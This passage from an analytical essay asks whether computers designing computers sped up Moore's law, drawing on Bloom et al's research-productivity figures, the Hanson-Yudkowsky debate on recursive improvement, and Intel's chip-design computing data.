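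Even if the hyperbola were correct, it would not prove that computers were speeding up their own improvement. The data on processing begin with mechanical calculators and continue through vacuum tubes and single transistors to integrated circuits. For much of that time, no electronic computers existed that could have helped design the next machine. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper about genome data, describes long exponential trends as stacks of S-shaped curves, in which each technology starts slowly, improves quickly and then levels off as another takes over. If each new technology happens to improve faster than the last, the overall trend gets steeper without any feedback.

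Nagy and colleagues also derive their formula from a model with no feedback from better computers to faster research. In the model, an innovation has many requirements and is complete only when the last of them is. Performance records can grow hyperbolically, exponentially or more slowly, depending on how the completion times are distributed.

Feedback is still possible, because better computers may well have helped engineers reach the next technology sooner. But we can't use the data to distinguish this effect from a lucky sequence of inventions. The data also come from a compilation published in 2006, so they miss most of the slowdown in processor speed.

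### The trend as a schedule

By the mid-1980s, chip companies were treating Moore's law as a deadline, which Mollick traces to competition over memory chips. Different companies' memory chips were much alike, so customers mostly compared prices, and the cost of making each chip fell rapidly as production grew. The first company to sell a new generation could therefore cut its prices before its rivals had theirs on the market.

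American companies learned this with 64K memory chips. They tried to get a head start on the next generation by building some of its innovations into the 64K chip, and ran into delays. Japanese companies, which had recently caught up through a government-subsidised research programme, instead improved their previous design and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick concludes that innovating faster than Moore's law now put companies at a disadvantage, just as innovating more slowly did.

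This suggests that progress faster than the steady pace may have been technically possible. A company with much better research tools might still have released its next chip on the usual date, because a more ambitious chip could have been late. But the American companies were late because the ambitious chip was hard to make, not because they were holding back one that already worked.

Later roadmaps turned the expected pace into detailed requirements for suppliers. Kahng's *Design-Process Integration and Shared Red Bricks* (2002) describes these requirements as partly a negotiating position. Chip makers who needed something in a certain year might ask for it a year early to be safe, and suppliers might ignore requests that seemed premature or too expensive.

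The roadmap marked a requirement in red if nobody knew how to meet it. Several requirements for printing and materials turned red six to nine years ahead in the 1999 edition and four to six years ahead in the 2001 edition. The editions were two years apart, so the date of this "red brick wall" had hardly changed. If the industry had been holding a large stock of unused solutions, the date should have moved further into the future.

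There are other reasons to doubt that the schedule hid much acceleration. The roadmap of the 1990s was meant to speed up progress and apparently did. If better tools had made research much easier, companies could have met the schedule with fewer researchers, but they used many more. Progress did not speed up after Intel and others reportedly left the international roadmap around 2012. The two-year rhythm ended soon afterwards, although by then the industry was running into physical limits.

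### Did better design tools change the pace?

Moore's law did not speed up when design tools improved, which suggests that the tools did not set its pace. It slowed in the 1970s, while engineers were starting to edit layouts and simulate circuits on computers. In the 1980s, automatic layout and synthesis greatly increased what each designer could do, but new nodes still arrived every three years.

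The acceleration of the mid-1990s is a better candidate, since it happened around the same time as the large gains from reusing blocks of circuitry. But it was an acceleration in manufacturing, and finishing a layout sooner does not enable a factory to print finer lines. Software may have helped through computer modelling, which Flamm lists among the technologies that went into new nodes. Cheaper computers made this modelling cheaper. Nobody has measured how much of the acceleration came from modelling and how much came from better coordination.

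Burg and Ausubel likewise argue from their density data that growth was not steady, even between the main changes of pace. In their account, density typically rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly at all for three years or more. They count six such waves and link most of them to new ways of making transistors, such as silicon gates around 1971 and printing with deep ultraviolet light in the 1990s. None of their explanations involves design software. By their dates, one pause fell in the mid-1980s, when Intel was starting to let software lay out parts of its processors. But they did not test for the effect of design tools, and with six waves in about fifty years, the overlap could easily be a coincidence.

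Tools could still have mattered by keeping design from becoming the bottleneck. The missing chips in Moore's graph give some idea of what such a bottleneck might have looked like. Between 1965 and 1968, people drew circuits by hand and digital electronics was still new. Mollick reports that production improved faster in those years than designers could use the improvements.

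## What happened to progress per researcher?

Chip makers kept Moore's law going by greatly increasing their research effort. By the best-known estimate, that effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at about the same percentage rate. Each researcher therefore contributed about an eighteenth as much percentage growth. This is compatible with the enormous rise in chip designers' output over much of the same period, because increasing a chip's transistor count by one percent now means adding far more transistors than it did in 1971.

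### How economists measured it

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) split growth into two parts:

**percentage growth in transistors per chip = research productivity × effective number of researchers**

For the left side, they assumed that Moore's law had held steady at 35 percent a year, which is the continuously compounded rate for doubling every two years. The more familiar 41 percent is the same growth compounded once a year.

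Many theories of economic growth assume that research productivity stays constant. Under that assumption, a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever, and doubling their number doubles the growth rate. If this had been true of chips, an 18-fold rise in research effort would have made transistor counts double about every six weeks by 2014.

To measure effort, Bloom and colleagues collected the research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment from around the world. They divided this spending by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Without this step, rising pay alone would make research seem to become less productive. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that the result isn't a headcount, because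 companies also spend research money on equipment and materials.

Large companies also do research unrelated to fitting more transistors onto a chip. Bloom and colleagues used patents to estimate how much of each company's research to count. Semiconductors accounted for 75 percent of Intel's patents in 1970 but only 8 percent in 2010. The baseline estimate appears to count all research spending by specialist chip companies and to use patents to adjust the spending only of conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung. The table shows how much the result depends on such choices.

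| Research spending included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Average change per year | Years for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | −6.8% | 10.3 |
| Every company weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | −4.8% | 14.5 |
| The same, but with half weight for conglomerates and some newer specialist firms | 11-fold | −5.6% | 12.3 |
| All spending by chip companies, patent weights for conglomerates, and the same half weight | 26-fold | −7.6% | 9.1 |
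| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 |
| Intel and AMD, weighted by patents | 352-fold | −13.6% | 5.1 |

The last two rows mostly reflect Intel's growth from a start-up, since it accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971. The range from 8 to 26 is a better guide to the uncertainty. Drafts of the paper's abstract put the rise in effort at more than 25-fold or more than 75-fold, but Bloom and colleagues kept the factor of 18 in the version they published in 2020.

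Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity may have fallen so fast in semiconductors, by 6.8 percent a year, because effort rose so fast, since new ideas get harder to find as research progresses. If so, the decline depends on how much research has been done rather than on time alone, and it makes more sense to look at the effort each doubling required. Between 1971 and 2014, transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times while effort doubled about four times, a returns ratio of about five. Each doubling therefore needed about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, each doubling would have taken 14 percent longer than the last, and only about ten would have been complete by 2014.

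Research productivity fell in other fields too. Bloom and colleagues found that it declined by about 5 percent a year for crop yields. For the American economy as a whole, it fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, also about 5 percent a year. Research effort in the economy rose 23-fold over that time, roughly as much as in chips, but it sustained much slower growth than in chips. Chips may have done better because computers help to design better computers, a feedback loop that corn lacks, or because chips had more room to improve. These figures can't separate the two explanations.

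### More gates per designer, less growth per researcher

The industry estimates that designer productivity rose at least 250-fold between 1990 and 2009, while research productivity was falling. Both can be true because designer productivity is measured in gates and research productivity in percentage growth, and each percent takes more gates as chips get bigger. Doubling Intel's 4004 meant adding 2,300 transistors, whereas doubling a chip with two billion transistors means adding two billion.

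The conversion from one measure to the other is simple:

**percentage growth per researcher = transistors added per researcher ÷ transistors already on the chip**

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, 2021) calculated that chips gained about 1.16 million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. There were 18 times as many researchers, so each added about 64,000 times as many transistors on average. But the chips they were improving already had 1.16 million times as many transistors, so percentage growth per researcher fell to about one eighteenth of its 1971 level.

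News reports sometimes missed this. The Register wrote in *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) that each researcher's output was 18 times less effective at generating economic value. Bloom and colleagues did not measure the economic value of chip research, and a one percent improvement may well have been worth far more in 2014, when many more people used chips.

The same conversion works for designers alone. A chip that followed Moore's law would have needed two to three times as many designers in 2009 as in 1990, so each designer's contribution to a doubling shrank by about 5 percent a year. That is close to the 6.8 percent for the whole industry, though the figures for designers are rough. Percentage growth per designer fell even though gates per designer rose 300-fold.

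Designers are also only some of the researchers whom Bloom and colleagues counted. Others worked on materials, factory equipment and manufacturing processes.

The same data give a rough picture of manufacturing alone. Research spending by the equipment makers and TSMC, which manufactures chips for other companies, rose about 15-fold between 1995 and 2015, or 8-fold relative to wages. Part of this increase reflects TSMC's own growth, since it was young in 1995. But the increase suggests that manufacturing research effort grew at least as fast as the industry's total, and design software could do little to prevent that.

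### Had the tools failed?

By 2014, researchers had fast simulators, automatic layout and logic synthesis. Bloom and colleagues measured what people achieved using these tools, so the 18-fold fall already includes the tools' benefits. If better tools had made the average researcher five times as effective, keeping progress at a constant percentage rate would have required a 90-fold increase in effort without them, instead of an 18-fold increase.

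Companies did not have to pay for all of this help. Researchers at Berkeley wrote Spice, for example. Bloom and colleagues counted only companies' research spending, and they point out that useful ideas from outside an industry make its research look more productive. But the research money chip companies spent on software and computers probably did count as effort. If a company had replaced an engineer with software that cost the same, its effective number of researchers would not have changed.

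*Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* describes the rate of growth as a balance between ideas getting harder to find and people getting better at finding them. In chips, ideas got harder to find faster than each researcher got better at finding them, and companies made up the difference by paying for more research.

But the fall in progress per researcher does not show that the tools helped, either. It would be the same if the tools had not helped at all and the problems had become only 18 times harder. To tell these cases apart, we would need to know how much progress the researchers of 2014 could have made with the tools of 1971. The closest evidence is the industry's estimate of what chips would have cost to design without various innovations, but it leaves out manufacturing and depends on the gains it assumes from those innovations.

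### Percentages or transistors?

Guzey and colleagues object that the result depends on the definition of an "idea". Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but rose 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. Both assumptions fit the historical curve equally well, because a steady flow of ideas that each add a fixed percentage produces the same curve as an exponentially growing flow of ideas that each add a fixed number.

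In *Must-Read*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) raised a similar objection to the draft with the 25-fold figure. By his count, chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. He saw no reason to be surprised that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density took 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling.

Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit, and suggest that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would have been a more accurate title. They chose percentages because living standards have grown exponentially for over a century. Guzey and colleagues agree that the nature of an idea doesn't matter if the only question is whether a constant number of researchers can sustain exponential growth. The same question matters for hyperbolic growth, which requires the percentage rate itself to keep rising. The lack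 of a natural unit is therefore a good reason not to say that chip researchers ran out of ideas, but percentage growth per researcher still fell.

They also complain that Bloom and colleagues choose whichever measure makes progress look steady. For medicine, the measure is years of life gained, because life expectancy has risen in roughly a straight line. When output is assumed to be steady, any increase in the number of researchers becomes a fall in productivity. The whole 18-fold fall in the chip estimate likewise comes from the rise in effort.

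One can, however, replace the assumed 35 percent with measured growth rates. By Flamm's dates, new technology nodes doubled the available density every three years in the 1970s and every two years shortly before 2014. On these figures, growth was 1.5 times as fast at the end as at the beginning, so research productivity fell 12-fold instead of 18-fold.

Progress per researcher fell further by other measures. Flamm reports that the cost of manufacturing a transistor fell by 20 to 30 percent a year for decades and then more slowly. *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that computer users care about processing power, not the number of transistors. Processor performance grew by 52 percent a year from 1984 to 2003, then by 23 percent, and by only 9 percent from 2011 to 2014. The research spending needed to double performance rose by about 18 percent a year after inflation, doubling roughly every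 four years.

This calculation is crude because it uses unsmoothed annual figures and corrects for general inflation rather than researchers' pay. The growth of research spending also levelled off around 2000, shortly before performance growth began to slow, so weaker investment may have contributed to the slowdown, though heat was a problem in any case. *Eroom's law strikes again* puts the projected cost of another doubling at more than $100 billion, when Intel was spending about $12 billion a year on research.

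### Who counts as a chip researcher?

Guzey and colleagues also tried to see whether plausible corrections could make the 18-fold rise in effort disappear. Their calculation has four steps:

1. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the increase from 18-fold to 8-fold. Bloom and colleagues had already reported this figure.
2. Semiconductor research also came to serve products such as solar cells and sensors. If this halved the share that was relevant to Moore's law, the increase was only 4-fold.
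3. Talented people may have left for software and other fashionable fields. If the typical chip researcher fell from the 99.75th percentile of ability to the 99.25th and produced a quarter as many ideas, effort did not increase at all.
4. Companies may have become older and more bureaucratic. If this made it twice as hard to turn an idea into a product, effort adjusted for all four factors fell by half.

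Guzey and colleagues themselves think it very unlikely that the number of researchers needed for a doubling stayed constant. They offer the calculation only to show that the estimate is fragile.

The assumption about talent reduces the figure by a factor of four, more than any other step. It comes from studies of mathematically gifted young people, in which those at the very top were about six times as likely to receive a patent later as those slightly below them. Bloom and colleagues argue that their method already allows for talent, because less able researchers earn less and so add less to research spending. Guzey and colleagues reply that pay varies far less than ability. Steve Wozniak's job at Hewlett-Packard paid him only 1.22 times the average male graduate's salary in 1976, when he was designing the first Apple computers. This is a fair point about individuals, but it is weak evidence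 that the average chip researcher became four times less productive.

The fourth step is a different kind of correction because if bureaucracy makes researchers less effective, their research productivity really has fallen, but not because ideas have become harder to find. The cause matters for predictions because a company can reduce bureaucracy more easily than it can reduce the difficulty of the physics.

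Bloom and colleagues replied to the essay in 2021 by asking whether anyone really believed that the worldwide effort behind Moore's law, adjusted for researchers' quality, had been the same in 1975 and 2005. That is a strong reply to the claim that effort did not rise, but it doesn't help decide whether effort rose 18-fold or, say, 5-fold.

The data could also be missing more research from the early years than from the later ones, which would exaggerate the increase. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including companies that are no longer household names, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor.

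They also assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles progress, although some researchers may duplicate each other's work. As a check, they raised the number of researchers to the power of three quarters, so that doubling it produces only about 1.7 times as much progress. The 18-fold increase in researchers then counts as roughly 9-fold. Duplicated work would account for a factor of about two in the measured fall, and harder problems for the remaining factor of about nine.

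### Newer evidence from companies

Economists still disagree about whether research productivity has fallen in general. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that it has, including flawed measurement and the possibility that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce. Klüppel and Knott (2022), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, found that American companies produced more new knowledge when they had more existing knowledge to build on. We would expect the opposite if the easy ideas were running out.

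In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) studied American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 and found that the returns to research had risen sharply. They conclude that research results must have been going out of date faster. A company could then get more from each research project and still need a larger budget, because it would have to replace its old advances sooner.

The most extensive reassessment is *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), who linked patents to census records for American companies over 45 years. They found that patents per dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. When a company increased its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent at the end. Companies with more new patents also grew faster, and this link did not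 weaken.

Fort and colleagues argue that Bloom and colleagues should not have inferred the difficulty of finding ideas from growth alone, since growth also depends on factors such as competition and regulation. This criticism is stronger for the whole economy than for chips, where output is measured by the number of transistors rather than by sales or productivity. Patents per dollar can also rise while progress per dollar falls. If each new patent contributes a smaller percentage improvement than the last, a chip company can file more patents every year and still need a larger research budget for the next doubling.

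## Did computers that design computers already form a feedback loop?

Engineers used each generation of computers to design the next, so there was a feedback loop, but people disagree about how strong it was. In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky guessed that if engineers had computers from ten years in the future, the doubling time in Moore's law would shorten from 18 months to about 17. A former Intel employee thought such computers would make chip design hundreds of times faster, though perhaps not the manufacturing improvements behind Moore's law. Neither estimate has been tested. Intel's data show that chip design came to need an enormous amount of computing, but that this computing still cost only a few percent of the company's research budget.

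### Tools that improve tools

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether an AI system could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints their posts.

Hanson started with the general point that people use some tools to improve other tools, and that these links can form a loop. When the loop is short and the links are strong, a whole set of tools may improve unusually fast. But Hanson thought such bursts usually ran out quickly. He counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

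Hanson's main example was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people could use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. Engelbart then led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals. Hanson argued that if tools that improve tools could give a small group a runaway lead, this team should have had one. But its tools did not make it radically more productive, even at improving those tools. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

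Hanson argued that a good tool takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

Yudkowsky thought the feedback had been too weak. Engelbart's inventions helped engineers a little, but not enough to produce many more inventions that would help them further. A small team also gets most of its technology from other people. If it creates 1 percent of the progress it relies on, making the team 50 percent more productive speeds up that progress by 0.5 percent.

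These explanations are compatible, since in both, most of the work happens outside the team. Engelbart's case is therefore a poor guide to what happens when a whole industry improves its own tools. The chip industry had the large community he lacked, and its progress still did not keep speeding up.

### The older-computers test

Tim Tyler, a regular commenter on the blog, thought the computer industry was already improving itself. Yudkowsky answered this view in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), which cast him as "our strawman". Tyler replied that he had not said the words Yudkowsky gave him but was happy to defend the position.

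Yudkowsky began with an example about money. A man who earns $100,000 a year buys a $10,000 bond and spends the $500 it pays him annually. He has used his earnings to raise his earnings, but his income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If he instead puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 percent and reinvests 80 percent of the interest, his investment grows exponentially, by 4 percent a year.

Yudkowsky suggested testing how strong the feedback is by giving the man an extra $10,000 and watching his income. His later income hardly changes if he always buys the same small bond and spends the rest, but if he invests half of any windfall, he earns more from then on and can invest part of that too.

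The equivalent test for Moore's law is to change the engineers' computers. Intel's engineers could be limited to the kinds of computers available in 1998, or they could be given computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, so that they could run programs on them but not copy their design. Yudkowsky expected the doubling time to change from 18 months to 19 in the first case and 17 in the second. He did not think computing limited Intel's research, because the company probably spent little on computing compared with salaries and factories. But he had never worked at Intel, and he invited corrections from anyone who had.

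At one doubling every 18 months, computers improve about 100-fold in ten years. Yudkowsky guessed that this improvement would make progress about 6 percent faster. The *feedback strength* is the percentage by which researchers' effective output rises when the technology they work on improves by one percent. If progress is proportional to that output, his guess implies a feedback strength of about 0.01.

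Yudkowsky contrasted these engineers, who use computers, with imaginary engineers who run on them as software, like the researchers in Solomonoff's scenario. Chips six doublings ahead of their own would make them think 64 times as fast, and their research would also go 64 times as fast as long as their robots and factories kept up. The feedback strength would then be 1. Strong feedback turned the investor's linear growth into exponential growth, and here it would turn exponential growth into hyperbolic growth. Yudkowsky stressed that the scenario was unrealistic and meant only to show what a strong loop looks like.

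### What chip engineers replied

A commenter called GenericThinker, who said he had designed chips, thought the guess was plainly wrong. He argued that 1998 hardware could not simulate something like Intel's latest research chip, and that the industry had needed better computers to reach its newest technology nodes.

Yudkowsky answered that Intel could link many old computers together. The company would spend more on computing, but he expected the cost to remain an insignificant part of its budget. He was less sure about simulating the physics of new chip technologies.

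The most informative reply came from Jed, who had worked at Intel and spent two years in process engineering, where he ran an AI lab. He wrote that more computing led to faster progress, that the relationship was probably close to linear, and that the effect was not small. His example was the slowest signal paths in a chip, which limit the whole chip's speed. Engineers find these paths by simulating the circuit's physics. A better simulation lets them leave smaller safety margins, but the available computing power usually limits how good the simulation is.

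When Yudkowsky asked Jed for a rough answer to the test, Jed separated design from manufacturing. He thought the design cycle would shorten almost in proportion to the increase in computing power, so a ten-year advantage would make it hundreds of times shorter. Manufacturing processes depend on many physical experiments that computers can't speed up. Jed had never designed a process himself, so he cautiously assumed that better computers would not help there at all.

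| Case | Effect of computers from ten years ahead | Implied feedback strength |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's guess for Moore's law | Doublings take 17 months instead of 18 | About 0.01 |
| Jed's estimate for chip design | Design cycles become hundreds of times faster | About 1 |
| Jed's cautious assumption for manufacturing processes | None | 0 |
| Engineers who run on their own chips | Research becomes about 100 times faster | 1 |

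Jed's answer weakens Yudkowsky's argument less than it first appears to. Manufacturing determines how many transistors fit on a chip, so on Jed's cautious assumption, better computers would not have sped up Moore's law at all. Intel could have used them to design chips of the same size much faster, but Jed saw little commercial sense in doing so. He thought its engineers would instead have tried more radical designs and got more performance out of the same number of transistors. With older computers, they would have kept to cautious designs and released new ones more slowly.

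Jed also pointed out that design cycles had stayed about the same length while chips had become hundreds of times more complex. New chips gave engineers more computing power, but designing the next ones required more of it. Yudkowsky thanked him and admitted he had not realized how heavily Intel depended on physics simulations.

### Does a loop have to accelerate?

Hanson objected to the word "recursive", which Yudkowsky used for strong feedback. If the word means that growth accelerates, then calling engineers who run on their own chips recursive assumes the point in dispute. Chip design is clearly recursive if the word means that several things help each other grow, but growth in such loops does not always accelerate.

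Yudkowsky agreed that the gains from some loops level off. One of his examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer and can make that code run faster. Using the compiler on its own code might make it 20 percent faster. If the added speed then allowed a few more improvements, the total gain might be 24 percent after a second round and 24.8 percent after a third, but it would never exceed 25 percent.

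Yudkowsky replied that he was asking whether giving Intel much more or much less computing would change its progress tremendously or only slightly, not whether Intel was recursive. Hanson asked where the line between tremendously and slightly was. Yudkowsky had not drawn one, which is a good reason to argue about the strength of the feedback as a number rather than about whether a process counts as recursive.

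Tyler objected that the test covered too little. He accepted that Intel's chips had only a minor direct effect on work inside Intel. But people elsewhere used those chips to write the design software that Intel bought, to design other parts of its computers and to publish information that its employees read. Taking new computers away from these people would presumably slow Intel more than taking them from its own engineers, though Tyler did not estimate by how much.

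In a later discussion, Tyler endorsed a further argument against Yudkowsky, who had treated Moore's law as what engineers achieve when they work at a constant speed and had asked what would happen if they sped up. Engineers' tools had been improving throughout, so the historical curve already includes the effect of better computers. Tyler therefore saw no reason to expect future progress to rise above that curve.

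The premise is right, and it weakens Yudkowsky's calculation. Suppose a simulation takes a day. When computers become twice as fast, a human engineer waits only half a day for it. An engineer who runs on the same computers also thinks twice as fast, so half a day feels like a whole one. As computers sped up, human engineers got more help from them per hour of thought. Engineers running on the computers would not get this benefit, so they would make less progress per hour of thought than the historical curve suggests.

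But Tyler's conclusion is too strong. Human thought was the one part of the loop that had never sped up, and speeding it up should still help unless engineers spend nearly all their time waiting for something else.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky recalled asking Ray Kurzweil why his graph of Moore's law continued at the same pace after computers had become a billion times as powerful as a human brain. Kurzweil replied that superintelligent machines would keep the trend going. When pressed, Kurzweil seemed to suggest that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them.

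Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He thought of Moore's law as the speed at which engineers overcome increasingly difficult problems, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. He imagined minds that think a million times as fast as people and get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. He thought it would be strange if they too needed 18 months to develop the next generation of chips.

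This is persuasive as a claim about direction, although such minds would still have to wait for factories and experiments. He also argued, less convincingly, that human engineers could not have kept chips improving exponentially if problems got harder fast enough to prevent explosive growth. But the industry kept adding researchers, and Bloom and colleagues estimate that a constant number would have needed 14 percent longer for each doubling than for the last. Even so, that is a small slowdown for engineers whose own speed doubles each time.

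### How much computing does chip design use?

Intel came to rely heavily on the loop. *Intel HPC environment for Silicon Design and Key Learnings* (Krishnapura, Nallapa and colleagues, 2009) reports that soon after the debate, the company used 64,000 servers, about 80 percent of its total, for chip design. Engineers ran more than 100,000 simulation jobs a week for each chip for several quarters before the design was finished.

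*IT@Intel Data Center Strategy* (Krishnapura, Achuthan and colleagues, 2025) covers the same computing system up to 2024, when it had about 35 times its 2010 capacity. By then, engineers were running 308 million jobs a week, lasting from seconds to several days. The table's unit of capacity is the performance of a server chip from about 2004 running Intel's design software.

| Intel's computing for chip design | 2010 | 2014 | 2024 |
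|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | 310,000 | 690,000 | 5.9 million |
| Units of capacity | 290,000 | 1.0 million | 10.3 million |
| Units of capacity per core | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Total cost (2010 = 100) | 100 | 93 | 133 |
| Cost per unit of capacity (2010 = 100) | 100 | 27 | 4 |

Capacity grew by almost 30 percent a year, mostly because Intel used 19 times as many cores. Each core did less than twice as much work in 2024 as in 2010. The total cost rose by only a third, though in 2022 it was briefly more than twice the 2010 level. The feedback loop is easy to see here, because Intel could afford so much more computing mainly because chips, which it largely designed itself, became cheaper and better.

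Logic design, which includes simulation, used about 70 percent of the computing in a typical project, and physical design used the rest, according to EnterpriseTech's *Inside Intel's 610K Core EDA System* (2013). Engineers often sent their designs to the largest data centres in the evening and looked at the failures the next morning. Finishing a run at three in the morning instead of six therefore doesn't save them time, although faster computers allow more tests each night.

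Mask preparation matters even more for the argument, because it connects computing directly to smaller transistors. By 2013, Intel was using light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres to print features as small as 22 nanometres. This light blurs patterns that small, so software has to distort the mask pattern until the blurred result has the right shape. In one processor with 60 layers, 20 were complex enough to need up to 30,000 cores each, and the calculations ran for days.

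Krishnapura and colleagues report that Intel's capacity for this work grew 631-fold between about 2005 and 2024, or roughly 40 percent a year, close to the pace of Moore's law. Intel rebuilt the system seven times to match its new manufacturing processes, from 45 nanometres to 18A, and capacity rose about 2.5-fold on average with each rebuild. This is good evidence for GenericThinker's claim that new processes needed better computers. It also suggests that Jed was too cautious when he assumed that computing made no difference to manufacturing.

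### Could Intel have paid for older computers?

Yudkowsky was right that computing took a small part of the budget. EnterpriseTech reported in 2013 that Intel spent several hundred million dollars a year on computing for chip design, including several tens of millions on servers. For each dollar spent on servers, it spent about four on licences and support for design software. Intel's research budget was around $12 billion a year around then, so computing for chip design would have been somewhere between 2 and 8 percent of it, and servers alone less than 1 percent. From 2022 to 2024, Intel spent between 1.6 and 2.1 percent of its revenue on all its information technology, according to Intel (2025).

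Computing took up a small share of Intel's budget because it had become so cheap, so the small share does not mean that Intel could have managed with old machines. A unit of capacity cost about seven times as much in 2014 as in 2024. At 2014 prices, Intel's computing bill for 2024 would have been about seven times as large, which would have been expensive but probably affordable.

Going back from 2008 to 1998 would have been much worse. The cost per unit fell by about 28 percent a year between 2010 and 2014. If it had fallen equally fast in the decade before 2008, the same work on 1998 computers would have cost about 27 times as much. A bill of $300 million would have become $8 billion, or two thirds of Intel's research budget several years later. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that Yudkowsky's "insignificant fraction of corporate income" was far too optimistic. Intel would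 probably have had to run fewer simulations, and the effect on its progress would have depended on how useful the cancelled ones were.

Yudkowsky's suggestion of linking old computers together would have worked for some of the jobs. In Intel's tests, six servers with its 2009 processors finished a mask-correction task in about ten and a half minutes. Thirty servers with 2006 processors took a little over a minute longer and drew four times as much power. Engineers can also spread separate simulations over as many machines as they like. But EnterpriseTech reported that splitting a single logic simulation into eight parts made it at most 2.3 times as fast. About 5 percent of the design servers in 2009 had between 128 gigabytes and a terabyte of memory, and their largest jobs would have been hard to divide among small machines from 1998.

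### What happened when computers changed?

The closest thing to a real test came when individual processors stopped getting much faster. Jed had argued that Intel could not simply use more processors instead of faster ones, because few programmers could write software that ran well on many at once. Another commenter pointed out that if single-processor speed limited Intel's progress, Moore's law should soon slow down. For it to keep its pace, software for many processors would have to improve at exactly the rate needed to compensate, which would be a strange coincidence.

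Clock speeds stalled in about 2004, but new technology nodes kept arriving every two years until 2014. This suggests that the speed of a single processor did not determine when the next node was ready. It is weaker evidence about the role of total computing power, since Intel made up for slow growth in speed by adding cores.

After 2014, Intel took about five years to move from its 14-nanometre node to the next one, while its computing capacity for chip design more than tripled. A shortage of computing therefore probably didn't cause the delay, though the extra computing may have shortened it.

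The two halves of Yudkowsky's test may have different answers, because a tool can be essential even if having more than enough of it would not make its users much faster. Taking computers away could have slowed Moore's law a great deal, because engineers could not have checked the designs or prepared the masks for the newest chips. Adding computers from the future might have done little for transistor counts, because the factories would not have been ready.

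We can't tell from this how many months Intel would have gained or lost, because the company's data cover its computing capacity and costs but not how much progress an additional simulation brought. Krishnapura and colleagues report that matching servers better to their tasks made product design and validation 25 to 30 percent faster. This somewhat supports Jed's view that design speeds up with computing, but the figure comes from the department that chose the servers, and it doesn't measure how soon the next node arrived.

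Intel's planning makes the effect even harder to find. Yudkowsky suggested that the company might have adjusted its research spending to keep up with the pace the industry expected, in which case transistor counts could look the same whether the feedback was strong or weak. He thought it should be possible to find out, since somebody at Intel must have made those decisions, but he didn't know how to do so with the easily available data.

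## Why did better tools not bend the curve upward?

Design software sped up only part of the work behind a new generation of chips. Each technology node also made design harder, so engineers needed much of the software's help to keep up. Finishing a design sooner did not make the next node arrive sooner, so companies used the remaining gains to design more kinds of chips and to make chips that were cheaper and used less power. Economists describe such cases with "weak link" models, in which the tasks that improve most slowly limit overall progress. In these models, growth can still be explosive once machines do every task.

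### Each node made design harder

As transistors shrink, physical effects that designers could ignore at one node can ruin a chip at the next, so the design software has more to calculate. In 2009, the ITRS listed many such effects, including interference between wires. When wires run close together, a signal on one can delay the signal on its neighbour, so a program that checks timing can no longer treat each wire separately.

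*Workshops on Extreme Scale Design Automation (ESDA) Challenges and Opportunities* (Bahar, Jones and colleagues, 2020) describes how chip designers had to deal with more and more concerns. The first tools mainly had to fit as much as possible onto a small piece of silicon. Later, speed mattered most. Once features shrank below 80 nanometres, leaking current forced designers to control power carefully, and below 32 nanometres they also had to deal with unreliable transistors and wires.

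Design costs rose accordingly. Semiconductor Engineering's *Chasing The Next Level Of Productivity* cites estimates from the consultancy IBS that developing a chip costs almost three times as much at the 5-nanometre node as at 7 nanometres. At 3 or 2 nanometres, making and testing the prototypes alone costs as much as developing an entire 16-nanometre chip. Wong and colleagues estimate that chips become 50 percent more complex each year while designers become 20 percent more productive, so the effort needed to design a chip grows by 25 percent a year even with better tools.

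If this treadmill explains the steady curve, better software should make the same design on the same process steadily cheaper, and old software should fail on new processes. ITRS's estimate of design costs without newer innovations is some evidence for the first prediction, and the failure of the 2010 layout software on a newer process is some evidence for the second.

But why would design get harder at just the rate that cancels out the better tools? Yudkowsky asked much the same question about Moore's law as a whole. In design, at least, the two rates could match because companies choose how difficult a chip to attempt. A manager with 100 engineers and two years will usually plan the most ambitious chip the team can finish. With better tools, the manager plans a more ambitious one, and the project still takes two years. This would explain why design cycles at Intel stayed about the same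 length while its chips became hundreds of times more complex. It doesn't explain why factories offered twice as many transistors every two or three years rather than more often.

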